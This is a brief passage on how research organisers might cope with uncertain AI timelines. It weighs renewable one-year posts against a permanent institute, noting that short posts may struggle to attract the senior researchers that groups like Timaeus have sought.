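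Most organisers won't know which of these forecasts to believe. They can fund posts for one year at a time and renew them if AI develops more slowly than the AI Futures Project expects. One-year posts cost less than a permanent institute if the short forecast is right, but they are less attractive to the senior researchers whom groups like Timaeus have had trouble finding.
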